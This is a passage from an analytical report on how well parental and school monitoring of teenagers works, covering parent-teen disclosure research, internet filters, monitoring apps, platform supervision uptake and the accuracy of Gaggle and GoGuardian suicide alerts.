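Some withdrawal is normal at this age. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* (Lionetti, Palladino and colleagues, 2018) pooled 31 longitudinal studies of how these behaviours change as children grow up, but did not examine what effects they have. Parental control fell by 0.40 standard deviations, parents' knowledge by 0.25 and children's disclosure by 0.15, while children's secrecy rose by 0.19. Parents reported asking fewer questions over time, but their children did not report a decline.

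### Checking in secret

Asking a child about a party differs greatly from reading the child's messages afterwards, but research on asking often treats them as the same thing. Pinquart and Reeg count checking social media posts and questioning the child's friends as asking, and suggest that children may regard both as illegitimate. The pooled figures for asking therefore cannot isolate the effect of covert checking.

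Covert checking could backfire. Frijns and colleagues, citing work by Hawk and colleagues (2008) on privacy invasion, hypothesize that adolescents who experience their parents' questions and rules as an invasion may hide more. They showed that secrecy predicts later delinquency, but they did not measure whether feeling invaded comes before secrecy.

Other findings make the hypothesis plausible but do not establish it. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe American studies which found that trying to monitor what adolescents regard as personal could provoke resistance. In interviews, adolescents said they would tell their parents about something if they thought it was their parents' business or if they wanted support. Some would tell only if asked, and some held information back to escape unwanted control.

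Parents who openly ask more questions sometimes have children who hide less. In *Parental Solicitation and Adolescents’ Information Management*, adolescents whose parents asked more told fewer lies if the parents also strongly supported their autonomy. Fathers' questions also went with less secrecy when support for autonomy was low. These are associations, so honest children may make their parents more comfortable asking.

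### Suicidal thoughts that parents do not know about

The case for giving parents more information is strongest where it is most dangerous for them not to know. For *Parent-adolescent Agreement About Adolescents’ Suicidal Thoughts*, Jones, Boyd and colleagues interviewed 5,137 Americans aged 11 to 17 and an adult for each, nearly always a parent or step-parent. They asked both whether the adolescent had ever had suicidal thoughts.

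The Hospitalist's *Diverging agreement between parents and teens on teen suicidal thoughts* (2019) reports that 413 adolescents (8%) said they had thought about killing themselves, and half of their parents did not know. It also reports that 786 adolescents (15%) said they had thought a lot about death or dying, and about three quarters of their parents did not know.

When a parent believed that the adolescent had thought about suicide, the adolescent denied it in 48% of cases. These percentages imply that both reported such thoughts in about 205 families, only the adolescent did in about 205 others, and only the parent did in about 190. Parent and child agreed in 92% of all families, but almost always because neither reported such thoughts. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

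When a parent and an adolescent disagree, it is unclear whose report is right. Parents knew about half of the cases if only the adolescents' reports are right, and roughly two thirds if every report is right. The questions covered the adolescent's whole life, so a parent might remember an episode that the child has forgotten or doesn't want to discuss with an interviewer.

The Hospitalist reports that parents were more likely to know about an adolescent's suicidal thoughts when the adolescent had already received psychiatric treatment or the family had a history of suicide. Fathers knew less often than mothers. Parents of older girls knew more often than parents of younger girls, whereas for boys awareness fell slightly with age. A more recent study, *Discordance Between Thoughts of Death and Suicidal Ideation Among Latinx Youth*, found that in 8.3% of child-caregiver pairs only the child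 reported suicidal thoughts, and in 5.0% both did. About 62% of the caregivers whose child reported suicidal thoughts therefore did not know.

Many parents would therefore learn something new from an accurate alert. The denials matter too, because a parent who receives an alert will probably ask the child about it, and the child may say that nothing is wrong. Parents should not treat that answer as conclusive.

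### How a tool could leave a parent knowing less

A parent with an alert system has two ways of learning about danger: the alert, and everything the parent would find out anyway. If the two are independent,

share of parents who know = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *A*,

where *D* is the share who find out by themselves and *A* is the share of cases in which an alert reaches the parent. The tool raises *A*. If it also makes teenagers more guarded, it lowers *D*.

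Suppose 1,000 teenagers have suicidal thoughts and linked accounts, and the parents of 500 of them would know about the thoughts without any tool, roughly as in the study by Jones and colleagues. The other numbers are invented. In this example, 200 of the teenagers mention the thoughts to the chatbot, and in 56% of those cases the software detects the danger and delivers the alert in time, which is the rate implied by the earlier example of the chain. That makes 112 alerts, so *A* is 11.2%.

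| Parents who find out by themselves | Parents who know in total, with alerts |
|---|---|
| 500 (teenagers as open as before) | 556 |
| 437 | 500 |
| 400 | 467 |

If teenagers remain as open as before, the tool raises the number of informed parents by 56. The gain disappears if teenagers become so guarded that only 437 parents find out by themselves, and if even fewer do, the tool leaves fewer parents informed than before. Teenagers might also stop confiding in the chatbot, or use it without signing in, which would lower *A* as well.

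The calculation may be too pessimistic about alerts. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot may be the ones who tell their parents nothing. If so, all 112 alerts would give parents new information, and the number of parents who find out on their own could fall to 388 before the tool did more harm than good. An alert could also start a conversation that makes the teenager more open. But a guarded teenager may also stop talking about friends, school and parties, which no suicide alert covers.

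How teenagers react probably depends on whether they think the tool is fair. ChatGPT's linked accounts and Meta's topic summaries are not hidden from the teenager, unlike a parent's secret reading of a diary. Teenagers may also accept an alert about suicide more readily than a list of everything they have discussed, if they think their parents should know about risks to their safety but not about their crushes.

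None of the studies above measured this trade-off for chatbots. A randomised trial could, if the researchers questioned both parents and teenagers, as Jones's team did. The trade-off cannot be measured by counting the alerts a company sends, because the count leaves out what teenagers have stopped telling their parents.

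## Home filters, monitoring apps and platform supervision tools

A home internet filter requires much less of a guardian than an alert does. Once a parent has switched it on, nobody has to read a message, interpret it or decide what to say to the child. Filters are also much older than chatbots, and researchers have data on them from thousands of families.

### How filters work and what they miss

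A filter checks each site a device requests against a list of sites sorted into categories, such as pornography or gambling, and blocks the request if the site is in a banned category. Parents can install a filter on one device, or their broadband company can run one for the whole household. The major British broadband companies filter new connections by default, so parents there may have a filter without having chosen one.

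Filters let through some material they should stop (underblocking), for example because a new site is not yet on the list. They also block some material that is harmless or useful (overblocking). *Parents’ Survey*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that wants stronger protection against online pornography, acknowledges that filters can block information about medical treatment, drugs, alcohol and relationships. This is a particular problem for gay and transgender teenagers, who often depend on the internet for such information.

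Even with a perfect list of sites to block, a home broadband filter covers only part of a child's internet use. It doesn't cover a friend's phone, and some children know how to switch it off. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the filter can usually identify which site a child is visiting but not which page, so it has to block all of a large site or none of it. A parent could use one to block ChatGPT altogether, but not to allow only homework questions.

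### Do filters protect children?

The best-known studies are by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash at the University of Oxford. For *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), they analysed interviews from 2015 with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and a parent or carer of each. Of the adults, 115 used their broadband company's filter, 277 did not, and 123 did not know. Of the children, 14.5% reported at least one of seven bad experiences online in the past year.

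Children in filtered homes were no less likely to report any of the seven experiences, and they were slightly more likely to have felt pressure to share photos or information. The researchers calculated Bayes factors and found that the data were between 1.4 and 12 times as likely if filters made no difference as if they made one, depending on the experience. About 10% of the children knew how to get around a filter, and this made no detectable difference either.

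This is weaker evidence against filters than it looks. Most of the seven experiences, such as impersonation, password theft and fraud, are not things website filters are designed to stop. Only 2% of the children, about ten, had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. If filters did nothing, we would expect two or three of those children to live in filtered homes. With numbers this small, the study could easily miss the effect even if filters halved the risk.

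Przybylski and Nash then studied exposure to the material that filters are designed to block. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018) begins with a 2010 survey that provided usable data on 13,176 pairs of children aged 11 to 16 and their carers in 25 countries, nearly all in the European Union. It then reports a new survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their carers. The researchers preregistered the British study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. This prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the most striking one.

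To judge whether any benefit was worth having, they adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more patient to benefit. For filters, it is the number of households that must use one to spare one child an exposure:

households needed = 1 ÷ (share exposed without a filter − share exposed with a filter).

In the 2010 survey, 17.3% of children without a filter had seen images of nudity in the past year, compared with 11.6% of those with one. At that difference of 5.7 percentage points, about 17 households would need a filter to prevent one child from seeing such images. The table gives the results for each kind of material, with percentages calculated from the published counts. The British teenagers reported on the past six months.

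| Material seen | 2010, no filter | 2010, filter | Households needed, 2010 | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| "Private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Violent sex | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 39.1% | 39.4% |

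The 2010 figures probably overstate the effect of filters, because they don't adjust for age. Among 11-year-olds, 29% had a filter at home and 7.5% had seen any of the material. Among 16-year-olds, the figures were 15% and 35%. Because younger children were more likely to have a filter and less likely to see the material, exposure would be lower in homes with filters even if filters did nothing. Assuming equal numbers of children at each age, this difference would be about 3 percentage points. The actual difference was 6.7 points, which leaves about 3.6 points that could be due to filters, or one child spared for every 28 households with a filter.

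Przybylski and Nash considered a filter worthwhile only if ten or fewer households had to use it to spare one child. That is a strict test for rare material. Only 3.7% of children without a filter in 2010 had seen violent sex, so even a perfect filter would have needed 27 households to spare one child. A threshold of ten makes sense for a drug with serious side effects, but a filter that comes free with broadband might be worthwhile at 28 households, provided it doesn't block much that children need.

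In the British study, however, filters showed no overall benefit. About 39% of teenagers had seen at least one kind of material, whether or not their home had a filter. The only statistically significant difference was that teenagers in filtered homes were nearly twice as likely to have seen violent sex. Filters are unlikely to have caused this, and some parents may have turned one on after finding out what their child was watching.

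The paper concludes that filters are "entirely ineffective", which is a stronger claim than the data support. For all the material combined, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points less exposure in filtered homes to 6.5 points more. This excludes the ten-point benefit the researchers were looking for, but not a benefit of 3 or 4 points. Nobody checked whether the filters were on, and mistakes about that would tend to hide a benefit. The teenagers also reported only whether they had seen such material at all, so a filter that cut a teenager's exposure from fifty times to once would count as a failure.

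Filters may work better for younger children who come across pornography by accident. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions* (2024) puts the median age of first deliberate viewing at around 13 and notes that most young people see pornography by accident before they look for it. A nine-year-old who mistypes a search has no reason to get around the filter, unlike a 15-year-old who is looking for pornography. Neither of the Oxford papers separates accidental from deliberate viewing, and the British samples contain no children under 12.

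Przybylski and Nash called for a randomised trial with households signing up for internet service. A broadband company could run one fairly cheaply by changing the default for a random half of its new customers.

### What children think of monitoring apps

Parents who want to do more than block websites can install a monitoring app on a child's phone. These apps let parents watch and restrict what the child does. Some cover messages, location and browsing, so they can reveal far more than a topic summary. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) note that such apps are increasingly popular, but that it is unclear whether they always help. They cite earlier findings that too much restriction and surveillance can damage children's sense of autonomy and their relationship with their parents.

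For *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Ghosh and colleagues read 736 reviews that children had posted about 37 of these apps on Google's app store. Of those reviews, 76% were one-star. According to *Circle of Trust*, a later paper on the design of safety apps, the complaints in this line of research are that the apps are too restrictive, invade teenagers' privacy, and harm their relationships with their parents.

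Angry children are more likely to write a review, so the 76% does not mean that three quarters of children hate the apps. Suppose that 10,000 children have an app and 1,000 of them hate it. If 6% of those 1,000 post a one-star review and 0.2% of the other 9,000 post a better one, the app will have 60 one-star reviews and 18 others. That makes 77% of its reviews one-star, even though 90% of the children don't hate it. These numbers are invented, but a gap like this between the review rates of furious and indifferent children seems quite possible.

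A child's dislike of an app is also weak evidence about whether it works, since children object to useful rules such as bedtimes. The reviews are better evidence about cooperation. A teenager who resents an app has a motive to remove it or borrow a friend's phone, and may also tell their parents less.

It is harder to tell whether monitoring apps keep children safer. *A Matter of Control or Safety* (2018), a companion study, found that more parental control was associated with more online risks for teenagers. But teenagers who had been victimised online and had peer problems were also more likely to be monitored, so these problems may well have led to the monitoring. Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone reviewed the research on parental control tools and found evidence of both benefits and harms, along with large gaps.

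### How many families use the tools

Surveys suggest that about half of parents supervise their children's use of technology in some way. In a 2025 survey by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, 47% of US parents reported making full use of the parental controls available to them. In March 2026 the Angus Reid Institute (2026), a Canadian polling organisation, asked 295 parents whose children aged 10 to 17 use social media what they do about it. The answers depended heavily on the age of the oldest child:

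| What parents do | All | Oldest child 10–12 | Oldest child 13–15 | Oldest child 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict certain apps | 52% | 77% | 63% | 36% |
| Monitor activity | 49% | 62% | 59% | 37% |
| Approve apps before download | 48% | 70% | 58% | 34% |

Only 56 of these parents had an oldest child aged 10 to 12, so the figures for that group could be off by more than ten percentage points. But the decline with age is too large to be due to sampling error, and it occurs even though chatbot use rises with age and is highest among 16- and 17-year-olds.

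The platforms' own numbers are much lower. The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram were under parental supervision at the end of 2022. In early 2024, about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 60 million users under 18, or about 0.7%, had linked their account to a parent's. In written answers to the US Senate, the former Meta researcher Jason Sattizahn (2025) stated that the company's data showed that people using its virtual reality products overwhelmingly did not use the supervision tools.

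Meta announced in April 2026 that the number of supervised US teenagers had more than doubled in a year, but this is hard to interpret without a starting figure. A doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% of teenagers, or from 2% to 4%. At an August 2026 trial in which 29 US states accused Meta of designing its products to hook children, Instagram head Adam Mosseri could not recall whether the company had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on (SBS, *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure for ChatGPT's linked accounts either.

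Surveys and platform counts can differ this much without either being wrong. Survey questions usually cover any control on any device, and "monitoring" may include looking through a child's phone. Instagram can count only the families that use its own tool. Suppose 470 of 1,000 families use some kind of control. Of these, 400 rely on the phone's settings or a home filter, 40 have linked an account on another app, and 30 have linked one on Instagram. If the 1,000 teenagers have 1,500 Instagram accounts between them, a survey would find that 47% of families use controls, while Instagram would report that 2% of teen accounts are linked.

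Parents may also overstate how much they supervise their children, either because they don't want to admit to an interviewer that they don't or because they don't know that a time limit they set two years ago no longer works. In the British interviews from 2015, almost a quarter of the adults did not know whether they had a broadband filter. Use also varies by device. According to older figures in *Circle of Trust*, 39% of parents used control software on home computers but only 16% used it on their teenagers' phones or tablets.

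The platform counts are the better guide for chatbots, because alerts depend on linked accounts. In the earlier example of the chain, 10% of guardians had linked accounts, and alerts helped 28 of 1,000 teenagers in danger. At Snapchat's rate, with everything else unchanged, alerts would help two of the 1,000. In February 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would notify parents whose children repeatedly search for terms linked to suicide or self-harm, but these alerts also go only to parents enrolled in supervision, as Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

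### Why defaults matter

Teenagers rarely turn on optional tools for themselves either. According to internal documents shown at the August trial, adoption was 1.8% for Take a Break, which reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night. When Meta launched Take a Break in 2021, it announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, a figure that leaves out teenagers who never set them. Mosseri conceded that the company had not disclosed the low adoption, but told the court that usage had since improved significantly.

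George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's safety features, testified that managers did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers. The setting was hard to find in the app, so fewer people used it. According to SBS, he also testified that turning the safety features on by default would have noticeably reduced how much people used Instagram. A company that earns money from advertising therefore has a reason to offer a tool but leave it off by default. Meta later turned the features on by default in its accounts for teenagers. The newsletter Platformer reports that, under a 2026 settlement, prompts to take a break now appear by default after every 15 minutes.

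Defaults cannot solve the same problem for topic summaries and alerts. A company can set quiet hours for every 14-year-old without involving a parent, but it cannot send a parent an alert unless it knows who the parent is. It could ask for a parent's contact details when a teenager signs up, though some teenagers would give a false age or a friend's number. Restrictions that do not need a guardian can therefore reach many more families, including those whose parents would never have linked an account.

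### Project MYST

Even the few families who supervise their teenagers may not get a large benefit. The main evidence for this in court has become Meta's own study, Project MYST (Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends). Meta and the University of Chicago surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year but did not publish the results, which became public in February 2026 through two trials, in Los Angeles and New Mexico.

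A 20-year-old woman sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles over harm she attributed to their products. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jury that parental supervision and controls had made little difference in a study, according to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper. Lanier also said children who had been through trauma or stress were particularly vulnerable to addiction.

The Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* (2026) gives more detail from the New Mexico trial. One in three teenagers reported using Meta's platforms compulsively. The study found no link between parental monitoring and measures of the teenagers' attention or their ability to regulate it, whether parents or teenagers reported the monitoring. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist and paid expert witness for the state, added that teenagers who spent a lot of time on the platforms were more likely to have parents who were trying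 to supervise them and get them to stop.

Lembke used this to answer the claim that parents are to blame for not supervising their children. It shows that many parents of heavy users are trying. But it makes the main finding harder to interpret, because extra supervision by worried parents could hide a benefit.

Meta's public answers did not directly address the finding. Mosseri testified in Los Angeles that he recognised the study but remembered nothing specific about it. Delouya and Duffy report in *Instagram chief denies social media can be ‘clinically addictive’ in landmark case* (2026) that he also rejected the idea that people can be clinically addicted to Instagram, though he accepted that some use is "problematic". A company spokesperson said that the plaintiff had faced significant difficulties well before she used social media, and that the jury had to decide whether Instagram had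 been a substantial factor in her mental health struggles.

A survey of 1,000 families can detect a correlation of about 0.06 or more. MYST was therefore large enough to detect a substantial link between monitoring and self-control, but it could have missed a link as small as many in the meta-analyses of parental mediation. A result near zero fits that research, which found little connection between rules and compulsive use.

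The study is less informative about the supervision tools themselves. The finding quoted in court concerns parental monitoring in general, which many parents do without linking an account. If about 10% of the 1,000 families had used Instagram's tool, the study would be comparing 100 teenagers with 900. With a third of teenagers reporting compulsive use, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ten percentage points either way, so the tool could have reduced compulsive use from 33% to 25% without the survey detecting it.

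Meta could answer the question much better with data it already has, since it knows when each family enrolled in supervision and how long the teenager spent on Instagram before and after. It could also invite randomly chosen families to enrol and compare their teenagers with those in families it had not invited. This would show whether supervision changes behaviour or mostly attracts parents who are already worried.

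## Automated alerts from school monitoring software

American schools began sending adults automated alerts about young people long before chatbot companies did. Their software scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices and warns staff about signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence. One of the largest vendors, Gaggle (2021), told three US senators that it had been doing this for 12 years. By 2025 it covered about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). The Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* reports that the chief executive of a competitor, GoGuardian, said about half of US public schools had installed the company's products.

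Few parents link accounts, but school monitoring starts without any action by a parent because the school controls the account. Some parents don't know about the monitoring. Tim Reiland, a father of two teenagers in Owasso, Oklahoma, learned that the district used Gaggle only when he asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school.

GoGuardian (2025) announced in September that its alert product, Beacon, could now detect signs of self-harm in pupils' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI.

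### From a pupil's sentence to a phone call

In its letter to the senators, Gaggle described what happens between a pupil's typing and an adult's response:

1. Software scans emails, documents, chats and calendar entries for keywords and for patterns it has learned from earlier examples. In December 2023 Gaggle added a product that monitors web activity.
2. A Gaggle employee reads each flagged item, along with the surrounding text, and discards false alarms.
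3. A second employee checks whatever the first passes on and decides how serious and urgent it is.
4. If the matter is not urgent, Gaggle emails the school's emergency contacts. If someone seems to be in immediate danger, it phones them.
5. If nobody responds after three attempts and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

The school chooses who receives the alerts. They may be counsellors, but they may also be principals or superintendents with no clinical training. They decide whether to speak to the pupil, call the family or do both. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. Those parents hear from someone who has seen what the child wrote and can explain it, whereas a chatbot company's alert goes straight to the parent.

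Outside school hours, Beacon alerts another contact in the area, which in some districts means the police. In Baltimore, police responded to alerts when school staff were unavailable, according to the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY. Gaggle offers an AfterHours service, in which its crisis counsellors contact a parent directly and the school finds out the next school day.

Gaggle weakened privacy by letting emergency contacts open screenshots from their phones without logging in, so that they could respond quickly at night. When reporters requested records from Vancouver's schools, the district accidentally gave them working links to almost 3,500 sensitive documents, including pupils' names. Gaggle has since limited access without a login to the first 72 hours.

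### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Very few pupils are in acute danger at any one time, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag pupils who are safe. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 pupils are in acute danger. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, that adds 999 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that concern a pupil in danger, is

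90 ÷ (90 + 999) = 8.3%.

Now suppose that human reviewers read all 1,089 flags, keep 90% of the true ones and discard 95% of the false ones.

| Stage | Pupils in danger | Pupils not in danger | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 81 | 50 | 62% |

Alerts are far more likely to be correct after review, but the reviewers dismiss alerts about nine pupils who are in danger, on top of the ten the software missed. The result also depends heavily on how good the reviewers are: if they discarded only 80% of the false flags, the positive predictive value would be 29%. If only 10 pupils in 100,000 were in danger, the original reviewers would raise the positive predictive value from about 1% to just 14%.

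OpenAI also has people review flagged conversations before it alerts a parent, so the same arithmetic applies to ChatGPT.

Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) shows how much reviewers discard in practice. In the 2024–25 school year, the company scanned nearly 6.9 billion items. Its staff reviewed 8.7 million and reported 482,203 incidents to schools, 26,855 of them by emergency phone call. That is about one incident for every 18 items reviewed, though reviewers passed on a larger share of items if some incidents involved several. In the example, reviewers passed on about one flag in eight.

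These figures don't show how many of the discarded items came from pupils in danger, and neither do Gaggle's tests of its software. The company told the senators that it tests each new model on 25 million already labelled items. If its own reviewers supplied those labels, as they did for the training data, a high score shows only that the software classifies items as the reviewers do, not that either identifies the pupils who need help. To estimate how many they miss, researchers would have to compare the alerts with independent evidence, such as hospital records.

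### What happened in four districts

Vendors rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from school districts' records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the Associated Press obtained the Lawrence district's records through a public records request.

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues |
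| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils | About 10% of all pupils had an alert |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 led to involuntary hospitalisation |

The most direct evidence of how well human review works comes from Lawrence. Little more than a third of the alerts that reached Lawrence concerned a real issue, although Gaggle had told the senators that its reviewers keep false alarms from reaching schools. The share concerning acute danger must have been lower, because officials could also count less serious problems as issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also wrongly flagged pupils in a photography class for nudity, as copies of the pictures showed. The district later adjusted the settings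 to reduce false alerts.

Most of the alerts in Vancouver probably did not concern acute danger, because there were so many of them. One pupil in ten had an alert within a year, as did about one in four at one arts school. In the study by Jones and colleagues, only 8% of adolescents said they had *ever* thought about killing themselves. Gaggle also looks for bullying, threats and drug use, so an alert about a pupil who is not suicidal may still be correct. But one alert in Vancouver flagged a short story with a mildly violent scene.

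Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils but received only about 125 alerts a year, close to the 131 in the example. Roughly one in seven alerts led to an involuntary hospitalisation. The alert count comes from the district's school safety programme, which may have received only the more serious alerts. A hospitalisation doesn't prove that the alert was right, since police or clinicians can also misjudge a child, and an alert that didn't lead to one wasn't necessarily a false alarm.

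Some staff see value even in mistaken alerts. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said an alert is a chance to meet a pupil and build a relationship.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false or trivial alerts may stop reading them carefully or at all, a problem called alert fatigue. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that a district with about 400 pupils has received hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022 from Bark, another monitoring company. That is at least 200,000 alerts, or 500 per pupil. At one minute each, one person would need at least 83 40-hour weeks to read them. The Vancouver counsellor, by contrast, receives three or four Gaggle alerts a month and can realistically follow up each one.

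School staff quoted by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes such monitoring, also describe receiving many alerts. One administrator who tried Bark for self-harm alerts said that all of them were false, even at the lowest setting. The group chose quotations that support its case, but the base-rate calculation would also predict many false alerts from a system that sends flags without good human review.

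Nobody seems to have measured how much less often school staff follow up alerts as the number of alerts grows. In the earlier example, schools receive 1,089 alerts without review, 90 of them about pupils in danger. With review, they receive 131, of which 81 are about pupils in danger. Staff who follow up every reviewed alert would find those 81 pupils. To find as many without review, they would have to follow up at least 90% of the alerts. If the larger number of alerts led them to check only half, they would find 45.

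A parent receives alerts about one or two children, so volume is less of a problem than it is for a school. But a parent whose first alert is false has little else to go on and may take the second less seriously, whereas a counsellor who has seen fifty alerts knows that some false ones are normal.

### When alerts help and when they harm

The strongest stories in favour of the software involve families who did not know their child was in danger. On a Friday evening, the principal of Keene High School received an alert about a girl who seemed suicidal. The school's computer records were down, so the principal, the assistant principal and the local police chief rushed to the school to get her parents' contact details on paper. They reached the girl's mother, who found her in time. The principal told Gaggle that the mother had not known how much her daughter was struggling, and that the girl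 would have died without the alert.

*Talking Out of School*, from NextDraft, quotes a New York Times report about Madi, a teenager in Neosho, Missouri, who messaged a friend about her plan to kill herself while her family slept. Monitoring software alerted the school's head counsellor, who contacted the police. Madi had already begun to harm herself when her mother and a police officer reached her and rushed her to hospital. An alert sent only to her sleeping parents might have gone unread until morning.

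Some pupils use the monitoring to ask for help. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent of a school district near Seattle, said that a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote messages knowing that staff would read them. The pupil could ask for help this way because they knew about the monitoring and trusted the person reading the messages.

These cases make it likely that alerts sometimes save lives, although vendors publicise their successes and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the alert.

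Automated alerts can also harm students. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she could not speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so the school had little discretion to treat the message as a bad joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the message as "a teachable moment".

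Police involvement extends beyond a few well-known cases. WHYY reports that in a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 44% of teachers said police had contacted at least one pupil at their school because of something the software flagged. The figure is a share of teachers, not of flagged pupils, and several teachers at one school may have been referring to the same pupil. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine summarising the New York Times investigation, describes a night-time police visit to a girl's home over a poem she had written.

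An alert can also reveal something the pupil had good reason to keep private. In the documents from Vancouver, at least six pupils had potentially been outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff in Durham's pilot found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted in 2023 to stop using it. The Durham case is more worrying for chatbot alerts, because those alerts go to the family first. Even an accurate alert about self-harm can put a child at risk if it leads parents to the reason for the distress.

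Monitoring can also discourage pupils from looking for information. Once Reiland's daughter Zoe knew about Gaggle, she stopped using her school laptop to search for anything personal, including questions about her period. She was not in danger, but a pupil who is may do the same, leaving the software nothing to detect. In Lawrence, current and former pupils sued the district over what they regard as unconstitutional surveillance. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods.

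### Do alerts prevent suicides?

In 2023 the research organisation RAND reviewed the evidence and interviewed school staff, parents and others. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and no comprehensive study of how the software affects suicide prevention. The interviews gave some grounds for optimism. One superintendent, the researchers wrote in Time, said the software can identify pupils whom staff did not already know to be at risk. But people also worried about sensitive data and the lack of research on accuracy, according to K-12 Dive. RAND advised schools to tell pupils and their carers about the monitoring.

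Vendors' counts cannot replace that research. GoGuardian announced that Beacon had prevented physical harm to an estimated 18,623 students. According to a footnote, this is the number of at-risk students Beacon notified schools about. The claim would be true only if every alert was correct, every student would otherwise have been hurt, and every school's response worked.

Gaggle reports that it saved 1,088 lives in 2024–25. It told the senators that suicide killed just over 6,000 Americans aged 12 to 24 each year before the pandemic, or about 11 per 100,000. At that rate, about 650 of Gaggle's 6 million pupils would die by suicide in a year. The true number would be lower, since many of them are younger than 12. Unless Gaggle's pupils are at unusually high risk, it claims to have saved more lives than suicide would have taken.

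*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint from April 2025, provides better evidence. It compares 65 counties where schools used Beacon continuously with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021–22 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained significant after adjusting for demographic and regional factors.

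The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in the two groups' death rates rather than the rates themselves. Suppose both groups start at 10 deaths per 100,000, and the rate then falls to 9 with the software and rises to 12 without it. The estimated effect of the software is then 3 deaths prevented per 100,000. This estimate is right only if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is a risky assumption for the pandemic years, when life changed more in some counties than in others. Schools that kept Beacon running throughout may also have had more money or more counsellors.

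The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. Beacon can only help young people whose schools use it and who reveal their distress on a school account or device. If 60% of the young people who would otherwise die by suicide attend such schools, and half of those write something the software could detect, Beacon could reach 30% of all those who would otherwise die. It would have to save 88% of that group to reduce the county's rate by 26.4%. These percentages are invented, but an effect that large would require nearly every step to work almost perfectly, so some of the difference probably has another cause.

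GoGuardian also has a commercial interest in the result. It promoted the study with a footnote that begins "We analyzed", which suggests that the company carried out the study. According to the abstract, the study provides limited evidence about cause.

Neosho's record is even harder to interpret. GoGuardian reports that the district once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average, but had no suicides in the four years after it introduced Beacon. The district also introduced community programmes to meet pupils' physical and emotional needs, which may have helped. In a small district, a few deaths can produce a very high rate, which would probably have fallen without Beacon. A district of 5,000 pupils with a long-run rate of 5 suicides per 100,000 a year would have none in about 37% of four-year periods.

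Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher, argues that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as employing one more counsellor. Nobody seems to have tested whether the software or the extra counsellor would help more pupils.

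## ChatGPT's parental controls and safety alerts

ChatGPT's safety alerts work much like the ones Gaggle sends to schools, but the parent who receives one never sees what the teenager wrote.

### From a lawsuit to parental controls

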